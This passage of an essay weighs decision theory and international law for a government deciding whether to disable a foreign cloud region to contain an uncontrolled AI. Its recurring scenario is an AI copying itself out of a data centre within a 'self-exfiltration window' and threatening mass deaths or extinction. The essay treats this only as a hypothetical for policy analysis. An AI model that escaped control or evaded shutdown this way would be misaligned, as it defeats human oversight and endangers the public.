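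A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to state. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous *N*. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result has a tiny probability, so a player who ignores tiny probabilities has nothing left to consider. The same problem can arise with an AI catastrophe. An AI might attack power grids, help someone make a pathogen, or cause a catastrophe in many other ways. An official who assesses each possibility separately may find them all below the threshold, even though the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind may be well above it.

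Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This rule doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides the outcomes. But the size of a disaster can determine the choice when its probability is just above the cutoff, while counting for almost nothing when it is just below. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences.

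Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with excluding improbable outcomes. People who do so become indifferent between a small risk of an outcome and a much smaller risk of it, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk. An official who had dismissed a threat as too improbable would have no reason to take even cheap steps against it.

In the shutdown case, the rule can cause the drastic action it was designed to restrain. Suppose the government ignores any disaster with a probability below 1 in 50,000. It puts the probability of extinction from the AI at 1 in 20,000, and the probability that the shutdown itself leads to extinction at 1 in 100,000. If it counts both risks, the break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000, which is higher than the risk from the AI, so the region should stay on. The rule removes only the risk from the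 shutdown, so the break-even probability falls back to 1 in 4 million and the government disables the region.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances, like those in a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect ignorance about how the world works. The probability that an uncontrolled AI would cause extinction is a credence of this second kind. Ignoring such a credence may be reasonable when its only support is someone's say-so, as with Pascal's mugger, but is harder to defend when it is low only because nobody has investigated, though they could.

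### When the expected loss has no limit

The probabilities so far were tiny but known. The economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when people have to infer the probabilities of extreme outcomes from limited experience. Under the assumptions of his dismal theorem, presented in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the expected loss from such outcomes has no upper limit.

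The theorem assumes that each further loss hurts more as people become poorer. Weitzman uses a standard formula in which the value of one more unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People also have to estimate from a finite record how widely outcomes can vary. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, each more extreme outcome adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

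As a simplified example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI kills 1,000 people, and that the probability falls by a factor of five with each tenfold increase in deaths.

| Deaths | Probability, if each step is 5 times less likely | Expected deaths | Expected deaths, if each step is 20 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | 40 | 2.5 |
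| 1 million | 0.008% | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 million | 0.0016% | 160 | 0.63 |
| 100 million | 0.00032% | 320 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.000064% | 640 | 0.16 |
| Total | | 1,270 | about 20 |

With the fat tail, half of the expected deaths come from the last row, and the total would keep doubling if there were more people to kill. With the thinner tail, the total stays below 20 however far the table continues. A shutdown that halved every probability but caused 200 deaths would clearly be worthwhile in the first case and wrong in the second. Both cases assume the same chance of a disaster that kills 1,000, so the government could not tell which case it was in, even with good data on disasters of that size.

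The number of living people who could die is finite, so the infinite result does not apply literally to the cloud-region case. Weitzman did not take it literally for the climate either. He showed that limiting the possible loss makes the answer finite but heavily dependent on where the analyst sets the limit.

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters a great deal but found that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are extremely averse to ruin. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything, which real societies don't do. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he added that the tail dominates only if society cannot learn about the danger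 and correct its course in time.

The point about learning matters most here. A government can change its climate policy over decades as evidence arrives, so it doesn't have to account for the worst case at the start, but the government in the cloud-region case has only hours. If a second test would take a day and the AI would spread in the meantime, that government is much closer to Weitzman's situation than to Nordhaus's.

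### When the argument itself may be wrong

In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had made a similar point about risk assessment in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the safety of particle colliders, a matter that also reached the courts. When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely improbable, the chance that the argument is wrong may be far larger than the probability it arrives at. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

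P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)·P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)·P(not *A*)

Suppose an expert concludes that the AI in the region has a 1 in a billion chance of causing extinction. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 arguments of this quality is flawed, and that if this one is, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the risk of extinction. This is a thousand times the expert's figure, so it makes up almost all of the total.

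A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model built on it, or in the calculation. One of the paper's examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted because they had assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the bomb would play no significant part in the reaction.

This is a good reason not to dismiss an AI threat because someone has calculated that it is very unlikely. The correction raises a probability of 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, which is above the threshold of 1 in 4 million. But the government probably also has an adviser who says that the shutdown can't start a war. If that adviser puts the chance that the shutdown leads to extinction at 1 in a billion, the same correction raises *r* to about 1 in a million. The threshold then rises to about 1 in 100,000, so the region should stay on. Correcting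 only the estimate for the AI would have led the government to shut the region down.

Arguments for alarm also need to be corrected for the chance that they are mistaken. In the 10,000-death case, the calculation after one alarm gave *p* = 6.6%, above the threshold of 4%. Suppose there is an even chance that the analysis behind this figure is mistaken, and that *p* is only 0.1% if it is. The correction then roughly halves *p*, to just under 3.4%, which no longer justifies the shutdown. This change is much smaller than the thousandfold increase the correction can make to a tiny probability.

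The weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster if the argument fails. In the example it was 1 in 1,000, with no evidence behind it. If it were 1 in 1 billion, the correction would change nothing. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous, so the government still needs other evidence for its estimate, such as how similar systems have behaved.

### Choosing by the worst case

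If nobody can supply these probabilities, the government could use a rule that doesn't need them. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi thought this absurd as a general rule. Someone in New York who was offered a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago would have to take the dull job, because the flight to Chicago might crash.

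People tend to assume that maximin favours the shutdown, because a catastrophe is worse than an outage. In the 10,000-death case, these are the deaths under each option:

| | AI is harmless or absent | Shutdown would prevent the disaster | Disaster happens either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the region running | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Disable the region | 200 | 200 | 10,200 |

The worst result of disabling the region is that the AI has already copied itself elsewhere, so the disaster happens anyway and the patients die as well. Maximin therefore favors leaving the region running. If the shutdown were certain to work, the last column would disappear and maximin would favor disabling it. In the extinction case, the worst outcome of both options is that everyone dies, so maximin ranks them equally.

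A related rule, minimax regret, compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. Leaving the region running could result in 9,800 more deaths than disabling it, while disabling it could result in at most 200 more deaths than leaving it running, so this rule favours disabling it. Both rules use the same table and no probabilities, so the government would have to choose between them on other grounds.

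In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner restricts maximin to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls's work on justice. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, which excludes the mugger's threat.

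The cloud-region case meets the first condition only in part, because analysts may know how often their tests go wrong even if they know little about what the AI would do. The second condition fails if the shutdown might not work, because the shutdown then guarantees no minimum worth having. If it is certain to work, the government would guarantee that no more than about 200 people die, but would give up the chance that nobody does. One could argue that losing this chance matters relatively little when the alternative is extinction, but that is hard to argue about 200 patients when 10,000 lives are at stake. The third condition needs care too, because a shutdown that might start a war also has an unacceptable possible outcome.

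### When the precaution is itself a hazard

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any action that might cause serious harm, are paralysing because they rule out regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, delaying a new drug protects patients from side effects, but some of those who wait may die of the disease. He argues that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

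The usual reply is that sensible versions of the principle are narrower than this. Many familiar disputes about precaution concern a product, such as a pesticide, where a ban mainly causes expense and inconvenience. A version that considers only deaths may then rule out the pesticide but allow the ban. This reply is much weaker for a shutdown, because the government would be deliberately cutting off hospitals, and the resulting deaths would be more certain than the ones it hoped to prevent. A principle strict enough to forbid leaving a possibly dangerous AI alone would also forbid the shutdown.

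Sunstein's replacement, the anti-catastrophe principle, applies to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Under this principle, regulators should identify the worst cases and try to eliminate the worst of them, while considering the costs and any catastrophe that the precaution could cause. In the extinction case, this supports a shutdown if the government has good reason to think the shutdown would work without leading to war. The principle is less useful when both options could end in extinction, because then neither eliminates the worst case. In the 10,000-death case, the government would also have to decide whether the disaster is large enough to count as a catastrophe, and Sunstein gives no numerical threshold.

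The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to answer the paralysis objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He says any usable version of the principle must specify how serious the harm has to be, how much evidence is needed and what precaution follows. He also requires consistency, meaning that the version used to justify a precaution must not also prohibit it. Among the precautions that pass, he says the government should prefer the less costly.

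In the 10,000-death case, a version of the precautionary rule that forbids any choice with a credible chance of killing 100 people fails because it rules out both options. Raising the threshold to 5,000 deaths would permit only the shutdown, since leaving the AI alone could kill 10,000 people and the shutdown would kill about 200. But if the shutdown could credibly lead to a war that killed millions, this version would forbid the shutdown too. The government could then demand stronger evidence of each danger, such as server logs that show the AI in the region or signs that the other state is preparing to retaliate. If it had the logs and saw no signs of retaliation, the rule would allow the shutdown. If the evidence for both dangers were equally weak, no standard of evidence would rule out one and not the other.

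Consistency therefore prevents paralysis in some cases, but officials could still decide what they want to do and then adjust the thresholds for harm and evidence until the rule excluded only the other option. Setting both thresholds before an emergency would make that harder.

Steel's preference for less harmful precautions is also a reason to consider measures that would kill fewer people. One is to suspend the accounts the AI is known to use, if that would work. Another is to phone the other country's government first. If that government agrees to the shutdown, or carries it out itself, the risk of retaliation largely disappears, and its officials can warn the hospitals before the records go offline.

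## The precautionary principle in international law

Sunstein's and Steel's versions of the precautionary principle are advice to governments. Governments agreed on their own version at a United Nations conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. The Declaration is not a treaty, but treaties on climate change, biodiversity and marine pollution contain similar rules, and states have argued about precaution in court cases over tuna, beef and paper mills. If the government in the cloud-region case wanted a legal argument for acting before it had proof, it would probably start with Principle 15.

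### The wording of Principle 15

The principle applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". A disaster that killed 10,000 people would qualify, and so would extinction. But the death of a hospital patient is also irreversible. The wording does not rank qualifying threats or set a minimum probability.

If a threat qualifies, a government cannot use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing measures against it. It can still reject a measure because it wouldn't work or would hurt too many people. The wording also doesn't clearly forbid a short wait for better evidence, since a government that waits a day for a second test is asking for much less than full certainty.

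The measures also have to be "cost-effective", which means they must be the least costly way to reach a given goal. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article about AI and human extinction, that this is not the same as passing a cost-benefit test. If suspending the AI's accounts would achieve as much as disabling the region, disabling the region isn't cost-effective. But if only disabling the region would work, it is the least costly way by default, whether it kills 200 patients or 20,000.

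More often, the milder measure will also be less effective. Suppose that suspending accounts would harm nobody and remove a fifth of the risk, while disabling the region would remove half of it and kill 200 patients. In the 10,000-death case with *p* at 6.6%, suspension averts about 130 expected deaths. Disabling the region averts about 330, which leaves 130 after subtracting the patients, so the two measures have almost the same expected value. The government can't choose between them on cost-effectiveness either until it decides how much safety it wants, because they achieve different amounts.

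Two other phrases narrow the principle. It concerns measures "to prevent environmental degradation", so an AI that killed people but left the environment intact would fall outside the literal wording. States must also apply precaution "according to their capabilities". *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on seabed mining from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains that the duty may therefore be stricter for developed states, and that what matters is a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. By that reasoning, a state with good tools for tracing an AI through server logs would have less excuse for ignoring an alarm, or for disabling a whole region when it could have found the right accounts.

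### A low probability of disaster

Principle 15 deals with uncertain threats, whether probable or not. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) deal directly with improbable ones. The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law, and its articles cover hazardous activities in one state that could harm people, property or the environment in another. Under Article 2(a), the risks covered include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

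According to the commentary, the test combines an accident's probability with its magnitude. The Commission gives no formula, but the obvious one is to multiply the two. A 1 in 4 million chance of 8 billion deaths is 2,000 expected deaths, so the AI might qualify even at the break-even probability in the original extinction case. The Commission excluded activities with a very low probability of merely significant harm, because the duties would otherwise apply to virtually every activity, but it named no minimum probability for a disaster.

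The Commission uses this combined effect to determine whether a state has to take care. Although the test resembles expected-value reasoning, it doesn't settle whom the state may harm in taking that care. Once a risk is large enough, the state where the activity takes place owes due diligence, which means its best efforts to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. The greater the hazard, the more care it owes, and this can include acting out of "abundant caution" without full scientific certainty.

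In the cloud-region case, that state is the one hosting the data centres. An ordinary data centre is hardly a hazardous activity, but an uncontrolled AI could arguably make it one, just as an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous in the commentary's example. The host state would then have to investigate and act. Other states that might be affected have a right to take part in managing the hazard, but they cannot veto the activity, and where jurisdictions compete, the territorial state's prevails. The articles therefore give the government that wants the shutdown good grounds to demand that the host act, but they do not authorise that government to disable the region itself.

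Even the demand has an uncertain basis, because the articles may not cover AI. They apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, they cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war. An AI that switched off a foreign power grid would do physical damage there, but not through any physical property of the servers it ran on.

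The articles also lack the force of a treaty. The United Nations' 2015 status page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on them. Pemmaraju (2023), formerly the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. The articles bind states only as far as they reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as obligatory.

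### Tuna, seabed mining and beef

Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a rule of customary law. Courts have mostly avoided the question by using precaution to interpret states' existing duties.

*Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999) is the closest of these cases to an emergency. Australia and New Zealand asked ITLOS to stop Japan's experimental fishing for a depleted species. Although scientists still disagreed about the state of the stock, the tribunal ordered the three states to keep to their agreed catches for the time being and to act with "prudence and caution". It did not mention the precautionary principle. A year later, an arbitral tribunal decided it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order.

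ITLOS was more explicit in the 2011 opinion, which concerned states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed. This was the Seabed Disputes Chamber's first decision, according to the ITLOS press release, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). The chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence. It said that the duty applies when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that a state which disregards such indications has failed in its diligence. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported that the chamber thought this held even outside the mining regulations that mention precaution, and that it saw "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law.

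An alarm with an 8.3% chance of being genuine, as in the earlier example, is presumably a plausible indication of risk. But the chamber condemned disregarding the risk, and a state can take a risk seriously in many ways, such as running a second test, freezing suspicious accounts or warning the hospitals. The 2011 opinion supports acting soon but leaves open whether the state should take the most drastic measure available.

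The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has been more guarded. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river between them. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the two states' treaty, but said this did not reverse the burden of proof. Judge Christopher Weeramantry had argued for reversal in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, because the party creating the danger may hold most of the information. His reasoning fits cloud computing well, since the provider holds logs that a foreign government lacks. Under the majority's approach in *Pulp Mills*, though, a government alleging that an AI was uncontrolled would still have to provide the evidence.

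Tribunals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have been the most sceptical of the principle. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), a dispute over a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the Appellate Body said that precaution still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law, and could not override the text of a trade treaty. The Europeans lost because they had not supported the ban with a proper risk assessment. However, the ruling also allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority of scientists, provided the sources are qualified and respected, and recognised that this matters particularly where the damage might be fatal. In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a dispute over genetically modified crops, a panel said that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law.

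The climate opinions have since strengthened the link with due diligence. In 2024, answering a request from small island states, ITLOS held that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases and that "scientific certainty is not required". In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ counted precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply their obligations, and connected it to the diligence they owe in preventing climate harm. That is a firmer position than in *Pulp Mills*, but a principle that guides the interpretation of other duties can only apply where such a duty exists, and no treaty or settled custom gives states a specific duty to contain an uncontrolled AI.

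### Evidence and proportionality in EU law

European Union law is more specific about how much evidence a precaution needs. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99, 2002), the drug company challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU feared the practice would breed bacteria resistant to drugs that people need. The court upheld the ban even though the science was incomplete. But it held that authorities may not take a precaution against a purely hypothetical risk, one based on conjecture without scientific support. They must first assess the risk using the best data available.

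This rule concerns how well the evidence supports a risk, not how large the risk is. A well-documented risk of 1 in a million could pass the *Pfizer* test, while a guessed risk of 10% could fail it. The break-even formula, by contrast, depends on the size of *p* but not on how anyone arrived at it.

In the cloud-region case, the government might have enough scientific support for one part of its argument but not the other. Server logs and a detection test with known error rates are scientific support for the claim that the AI is there. The claim that such an AI would go on to kill 10,000 people, or everyone, needs separate support. In *Pfizer*, scientists disagreed about how resistance passes from animals to humans, but there were studies on the question. If the government had no comparable evidence and just assumed that 1 in 200 uncontrolled AIs would cause extinction, as in an earlier example,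 a court that followed *Pfizer* could fairly call the threat hypothetical.

The European Commission set out how strong a precaution may be in a communication of 2000. It said that measures should be proportionate to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, consistent with their measures against similar risks, and open to revision as evidence comes in. The Commission warned that a total ban is not always proportionate, but accepted that it is sometimes the only adequate measure. Druzin and colleagues cite its statement that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". They also cite *Artegodan*, in which the EU's General Court interpreted precaution as giving public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests.

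That order of precedence would help the government justify the failed card payments, at least where the losses are only financial. It would not help justify the harm to hospitals, because public health is at stake whatever the government does. The preference for measures that authorities can revise also helps little, because restoring power to a region after 72 hours, if the alarm turns out to be false, would not undo the deaths caused by the outage.

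### Are states obliged to regulate AI?

So far, the cases have mostly concerned what the precautionary principle allows states to do. The jurist James Crawford likewise read the principle as a justification for regulating before the evidence is clear. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge at the ICJ, thought it could also oblige states to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply this second view to AI, arguing that international law already requires states to regulate it because of the risk of extinction.

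They begin with Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. In their view, the alarm among leading AI researchers is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and states may not use the disagreement among experts as an excuse for delay. They also argue that precaution now extends beyond environmental law, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the WTO's agreement on food safety, and EU law on health and consumer protection. The Rio Declaration put human beings at the centre of its concerns, so they see nothing odd in using its principles to protect people from a technology.

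Druzin and colleagues turn to the right to life to find a court that could enforce the duty. Under this right, states must not kill people arbitrarily and must protect them from threats, including those no human controls. In older cases such as *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues argue that the law has since broadened. The UN Human Rights Committee now expects states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody has died, and in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. In those cases, states had to license and supervise the activity and make its operators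 take practical safety measures, and Druzin and colleagues want the same for AI.

Arie Trouwborst, a specialist in environmental law, believes that states must take "effective and proportional action" against serious environmental threats even when the science is uncertain. But he wrote in 2007 that general international law confined the precautionary principle to the environment. Coming from a supporter of precaution, that view is awkward for anyone who argues that the principle already covers AI. The treaties on chemicals and food safety don't clearly refute him, because each binds only its own parties on its own subject. They could show that precaution is spreading to every field, or that it applies outside the environment only where states have agreed to it. The Human Rights Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution likewise concerns environmental degradation, climate change and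 unsustainable development. Extending the principle to AI is a reasonable proposal, but it seems premature to describe that extension as existing law.

John McGinnis, a law professor, objects to the policy itself, arguing that regulating AI for existential risk would hold back a technology whose substantial benefits are certain, while there is no consensus that the risk exists. He concludes that governments should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that this is a cost-benefit argument and that Principle 15 requires only cost-effectiveness. They add that McGinnis relies on Sunstein's paralysis objection, yet Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

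The reply is fairly persuasive about regulation, because a licensing rule that turns out to be unnecessary costs money and delays products, and a legislature can repeal it. McGinnis's argument has more force against a shutdown in one respect, since the certain benefits lost would include working hospitals, which are harder to give up than faster innovation. But his advice to wait for better knowledge assumes that there will be time to use it, and a government in the self-exfiltration window may have only hours.

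### From the source of the risk to bystanders

If Druzin and colleagues are right about the law, states have a duty to license, supervise and perhaps stop the people who build AI. They leave open what form the regulation should take, and they don't discuss whether a state may harm uninvolved people to contain an AI. Any legal support for doing so would have to come from the cases.

In these cases, however, the burden falls on whoever creates the risk or profits from it. The tuna order restricted the states that were catching the tuna. In *Pfizer*, the company lost a market for its antibiotic, and the climate opinions concern the states where the emissions originate. The 2011 opinion follows the same pattern for emergency orders, which the International Seabed Authority can issue to protect the marine environment. A mining company must guarantee that it has the money and technical means to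 obey these orders promptly, and if it doesn't, the state that sponsors it must step in.

An official who wanted to extend precaution to bystanders could compare the region to an unsafe factory. When a regulator closes the factory, its customers lose their supplies, and nobody thinks they should have a veto. Here the cloud provider is hosting the danger, and the hospitals are its customers. This is probably the best argument available, and it has some force for the card payments. It is much weaker for the patients, because they could die and because a regulator who closes a factory can usually give its customers notice. It also works only for a regulator, and the host state has that authority over the data centres while the foreign government does not. A government that disabled the region from abroad would have to plead necessity, the defence Hungary tried over a Danube dam project in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros*,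 and precaution alone would not excuse it.

One proposed law did address the harm a shutdown can do. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, and to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill covered only developers shutting down their own models, and it treated disruption as a reason to take care.

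None of these authorities supports deliberately harming third parties as a precaution, though none expressly forbids it, because no court in these cases had to decide the point. A government could argue that an unprecedented threat calls for a new rule, but it would have no precedent to support that extension of the law.

### The patients' claim to precaution

The same rules also protect the patients. A shutdown threatens them with irreversible damage, and by the logic of Principle 15, uncertainty about how many would die is no reason to postpone measures that would protect them. A regional shutdown also falls under the other category of risk in Article 2(a), a high probability of significant harm. The International Law Commission says that "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, so 200 deaths in another country are far above the threshold. The articles apply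 only to activities that international law does not prohibit. This limit would not help a government acting without the host's consent, because if its shutdown fell outside the articles, the most likely reason would be that it was already unlawful.

Human rights law gives the patients a stronger claim. To decide whether a state has taken life arbitrarily, the Human Rights Committee asks whether it acted under a law, whether the harm was proportionate to the aim, and whether less harmful means were available. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said in an opinion on environmental harm that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities that originate in their territory. If other courts applied this to a shutdown, the government would have to answer for harm to patients abroad, even if it had never dealt with them.

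All three of the Committee's questions are easier to answer well if the government has prepared. It can pass a law that specifies who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. It can agree in advance with host states on how to reach them within an hour. Such an agreement would also serve the duty to cooperate that ITLOS recognised in the *MOX Plant* case (2001), when it told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear facility. The government can also build the tools for suspending individual accounts, so that a milder measure is available.

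The host state also needs to prepare. The European Court has interpreted the right to life as requiring states to make hospitals protect their patients' lives, even where there is no specific threat. The state could therefore require hospitals to keep copies of their records outside the region and to practise working without those records. These preparations would also protect patients from ordinary outages and make a shutdown easier to justify. If they cut the expected deaths in the 10,000-death case from 200 to 100, the break-even probability would fall from 4% to 2%.

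## Courts on uncertain catastrophe and certain harm

A government that disabled a foreign cloud region without the host country's consent would need a legal excuse, and whoever judged that excuse would ask how sure the government had been of the threat. In expected-value reasoning, higher stakes lower the probability needed to justify acting. Courts have mostly been reluctant to accept this trade-off in cases about a dam, nuclear weapons, a particle collider and a theatre siege.

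### Necessity requires an established peril

The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros*. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. In May 1989, Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros, and it later abandoned the work because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and for wildlife on the river's floodplain. It argued that a state of "ecological necessity" excused the breach. In its 1997 judgment, the International Court of Justice agreed that customary law recognises necessity as an excuse, but only in exceptional cases that meet strict conditions:

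- The act protects an essential interest of the state.
- A "grave and imminent peril" threatens that interest.
- The act is the only means of protecting it.
- The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state.
- The state that acts did not help to cause the emergency.

The court readily accepted that Hungary's concern for its environment was an essential interest, but it found the evidence of a peril insufficient, holding that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. Many of the feared effects would have come from slow natural processes, and a committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had written that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction.

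The court said that however grave the peril Hungary feared might have been, it was hard to see it as certain enough to count as imminent. The court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. That might help a government that expected an uncontrolled AI to cause a disaster in several years, but the government would have to show that the disaster was certain to happen, and most people who worry about AI don't claim that.

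Hungary failed on other conditions too. It could have discharged gravel to protect the riverbed and treated the river water for drinking, and the extra cost was no excuse. It had also helped to create its own emergency by asking for the works to be sped up only three months before it suspended them. In a dissenting opinion in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, Herczegh (1997) found it surprising that the majority treated the ecological risks as known when the states signed the treaty, yet still uncertain.

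In 2001, the International Law Commission put similar conditions into Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. Its commentary sets a slightly looser standard of evidence. A state can plead necessity despite some uncertainty about the future, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Under the commentary, the threatened interest can also belong to the international community as a whole, so a government could claim to be acting for everyone.

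In the earlier example, the chance that the AI was in the region was 8.3% after one alarm. The danger was probably absent, so the government could not meet any ordinary reading of "clearly establishes". After a second, independent alarm, the chance rose to 89%, and the government could reasonably say it had established the AI's presence. It would still need evidence that such an AI would cause a catastrophe. The commentary's allowance for uncertainty might cover when the catastrophe would happen or how many people it would kill, but it less plausibly covers whether one would happen at all.

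The "only means" condition is also difficult. If the provider could contain the AI by suspending accounts, the plea would fail, even if suspension were slower or more expensive. But the court thought gravel and water treatment would have dealt with Hungary's problem, and it did not say what happens when the milder measure is less effective, as in the earlier example of account suspension.

If a government met these conditions, the size of the harms would then matter. Under the commentary, the interest protected must outweigh the competing interests on a reasonable assessment, and not just in the opinion of the state that acts. Preventing extinction would presumably outweigh 200 deaths in hospital. Preventing 10,000 deaths might too, though working hospitals are surely an essential interest of the host state, and the court in 1997 did not need to decide how serious an impairment would defeat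 the plea. The government might also have helped to cause the emergency, for instance if its own agency had trained the AI. Even if the plea succeeded, the government might still owe compensation, since Hungary accepted that necessity would not release it from its duty to compensate Czechoslovakia.

States have sometimes acted on necessity without going to court. In 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to spill its oil. After other attempts to deal with the spill failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested. An uncontrolled AI running abroad would also be a danger from someone else's property outside the government's territory. The cases differ because anyone could see the oil, and because the computers running the AI might also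 hold hospital records.

Russia's 1893 ban on seal hunting in part of the high seas is closer to a precaution. Russia feared that hunters would exterminate the seals, and it called the ban essentially precautionary while it sought an agreement with Britain. Hunters lost income, but nobody's medical care depended on sealing.

### Self-defence and the scale of an attack

A government might instead claim self-defence, which the UN Charter allows in response to an armed attack. The classic formula for acting before an attack comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces entered the United States and destroyed a ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

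Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible test in 2012, in a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups. To decide whether an attack is imminent, a state should consider all the relevant circumstances. He lists five:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
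- its likely scale and the damage it would do
- whether there are likely to be other chances to stop it with less collateral harm

Bethlehem's factors come closer to the break-even formula than anything else in these authorities. They include both probability and scale, so presumably a larger attack can justify acting on a somewhat lower probability. The fifth factor fits the self-exfiltration window, after which a government might not get another chance to act. But Bethlehem gives the factors no weights, and he also requires "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. A government may not know where or exactly how the attack will come, but it needs good grounds for expecting one. Scale can therefore influence the judgment of imminence, but multiplying a large *M* by a guessed *p* would not meet this requirement.

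The principles are one lawyer's proposal. The British and Australian governments endorsed his approach to imminence in 2017, but other lawyers think it gives states too much freedom. Roscini (2026) takes a stricter view in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. He says that preventive force against a merely possible attack has no basis in the Charter or in states' general practice, and that even force against an imminent attack remains controversial. If such force is lawful, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for alternatives. Roscini adds that a state doesn't have to try peaceful options first if it can reasonably expect them to fail. A government would probably have to phone the host state unless it had reason to think the host would refuse or the call would alert the AI.

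The bigger difficulty is whether an uncontrolled AI can commit an armed attack at all. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker has to be a state or can be an armed group, and an AI outside anyone's control is neither. Even if it qualified, self-defence against a non-state attacker must, according to Roscini, target only the attacker and not the host's infrastructure. Bombing a militia's camp can meet this condition, but disabling a shared cloud region arguably can't, since the region is the host's infrastructure and the AI is only one of its users.

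### The law of war and speculative advantage

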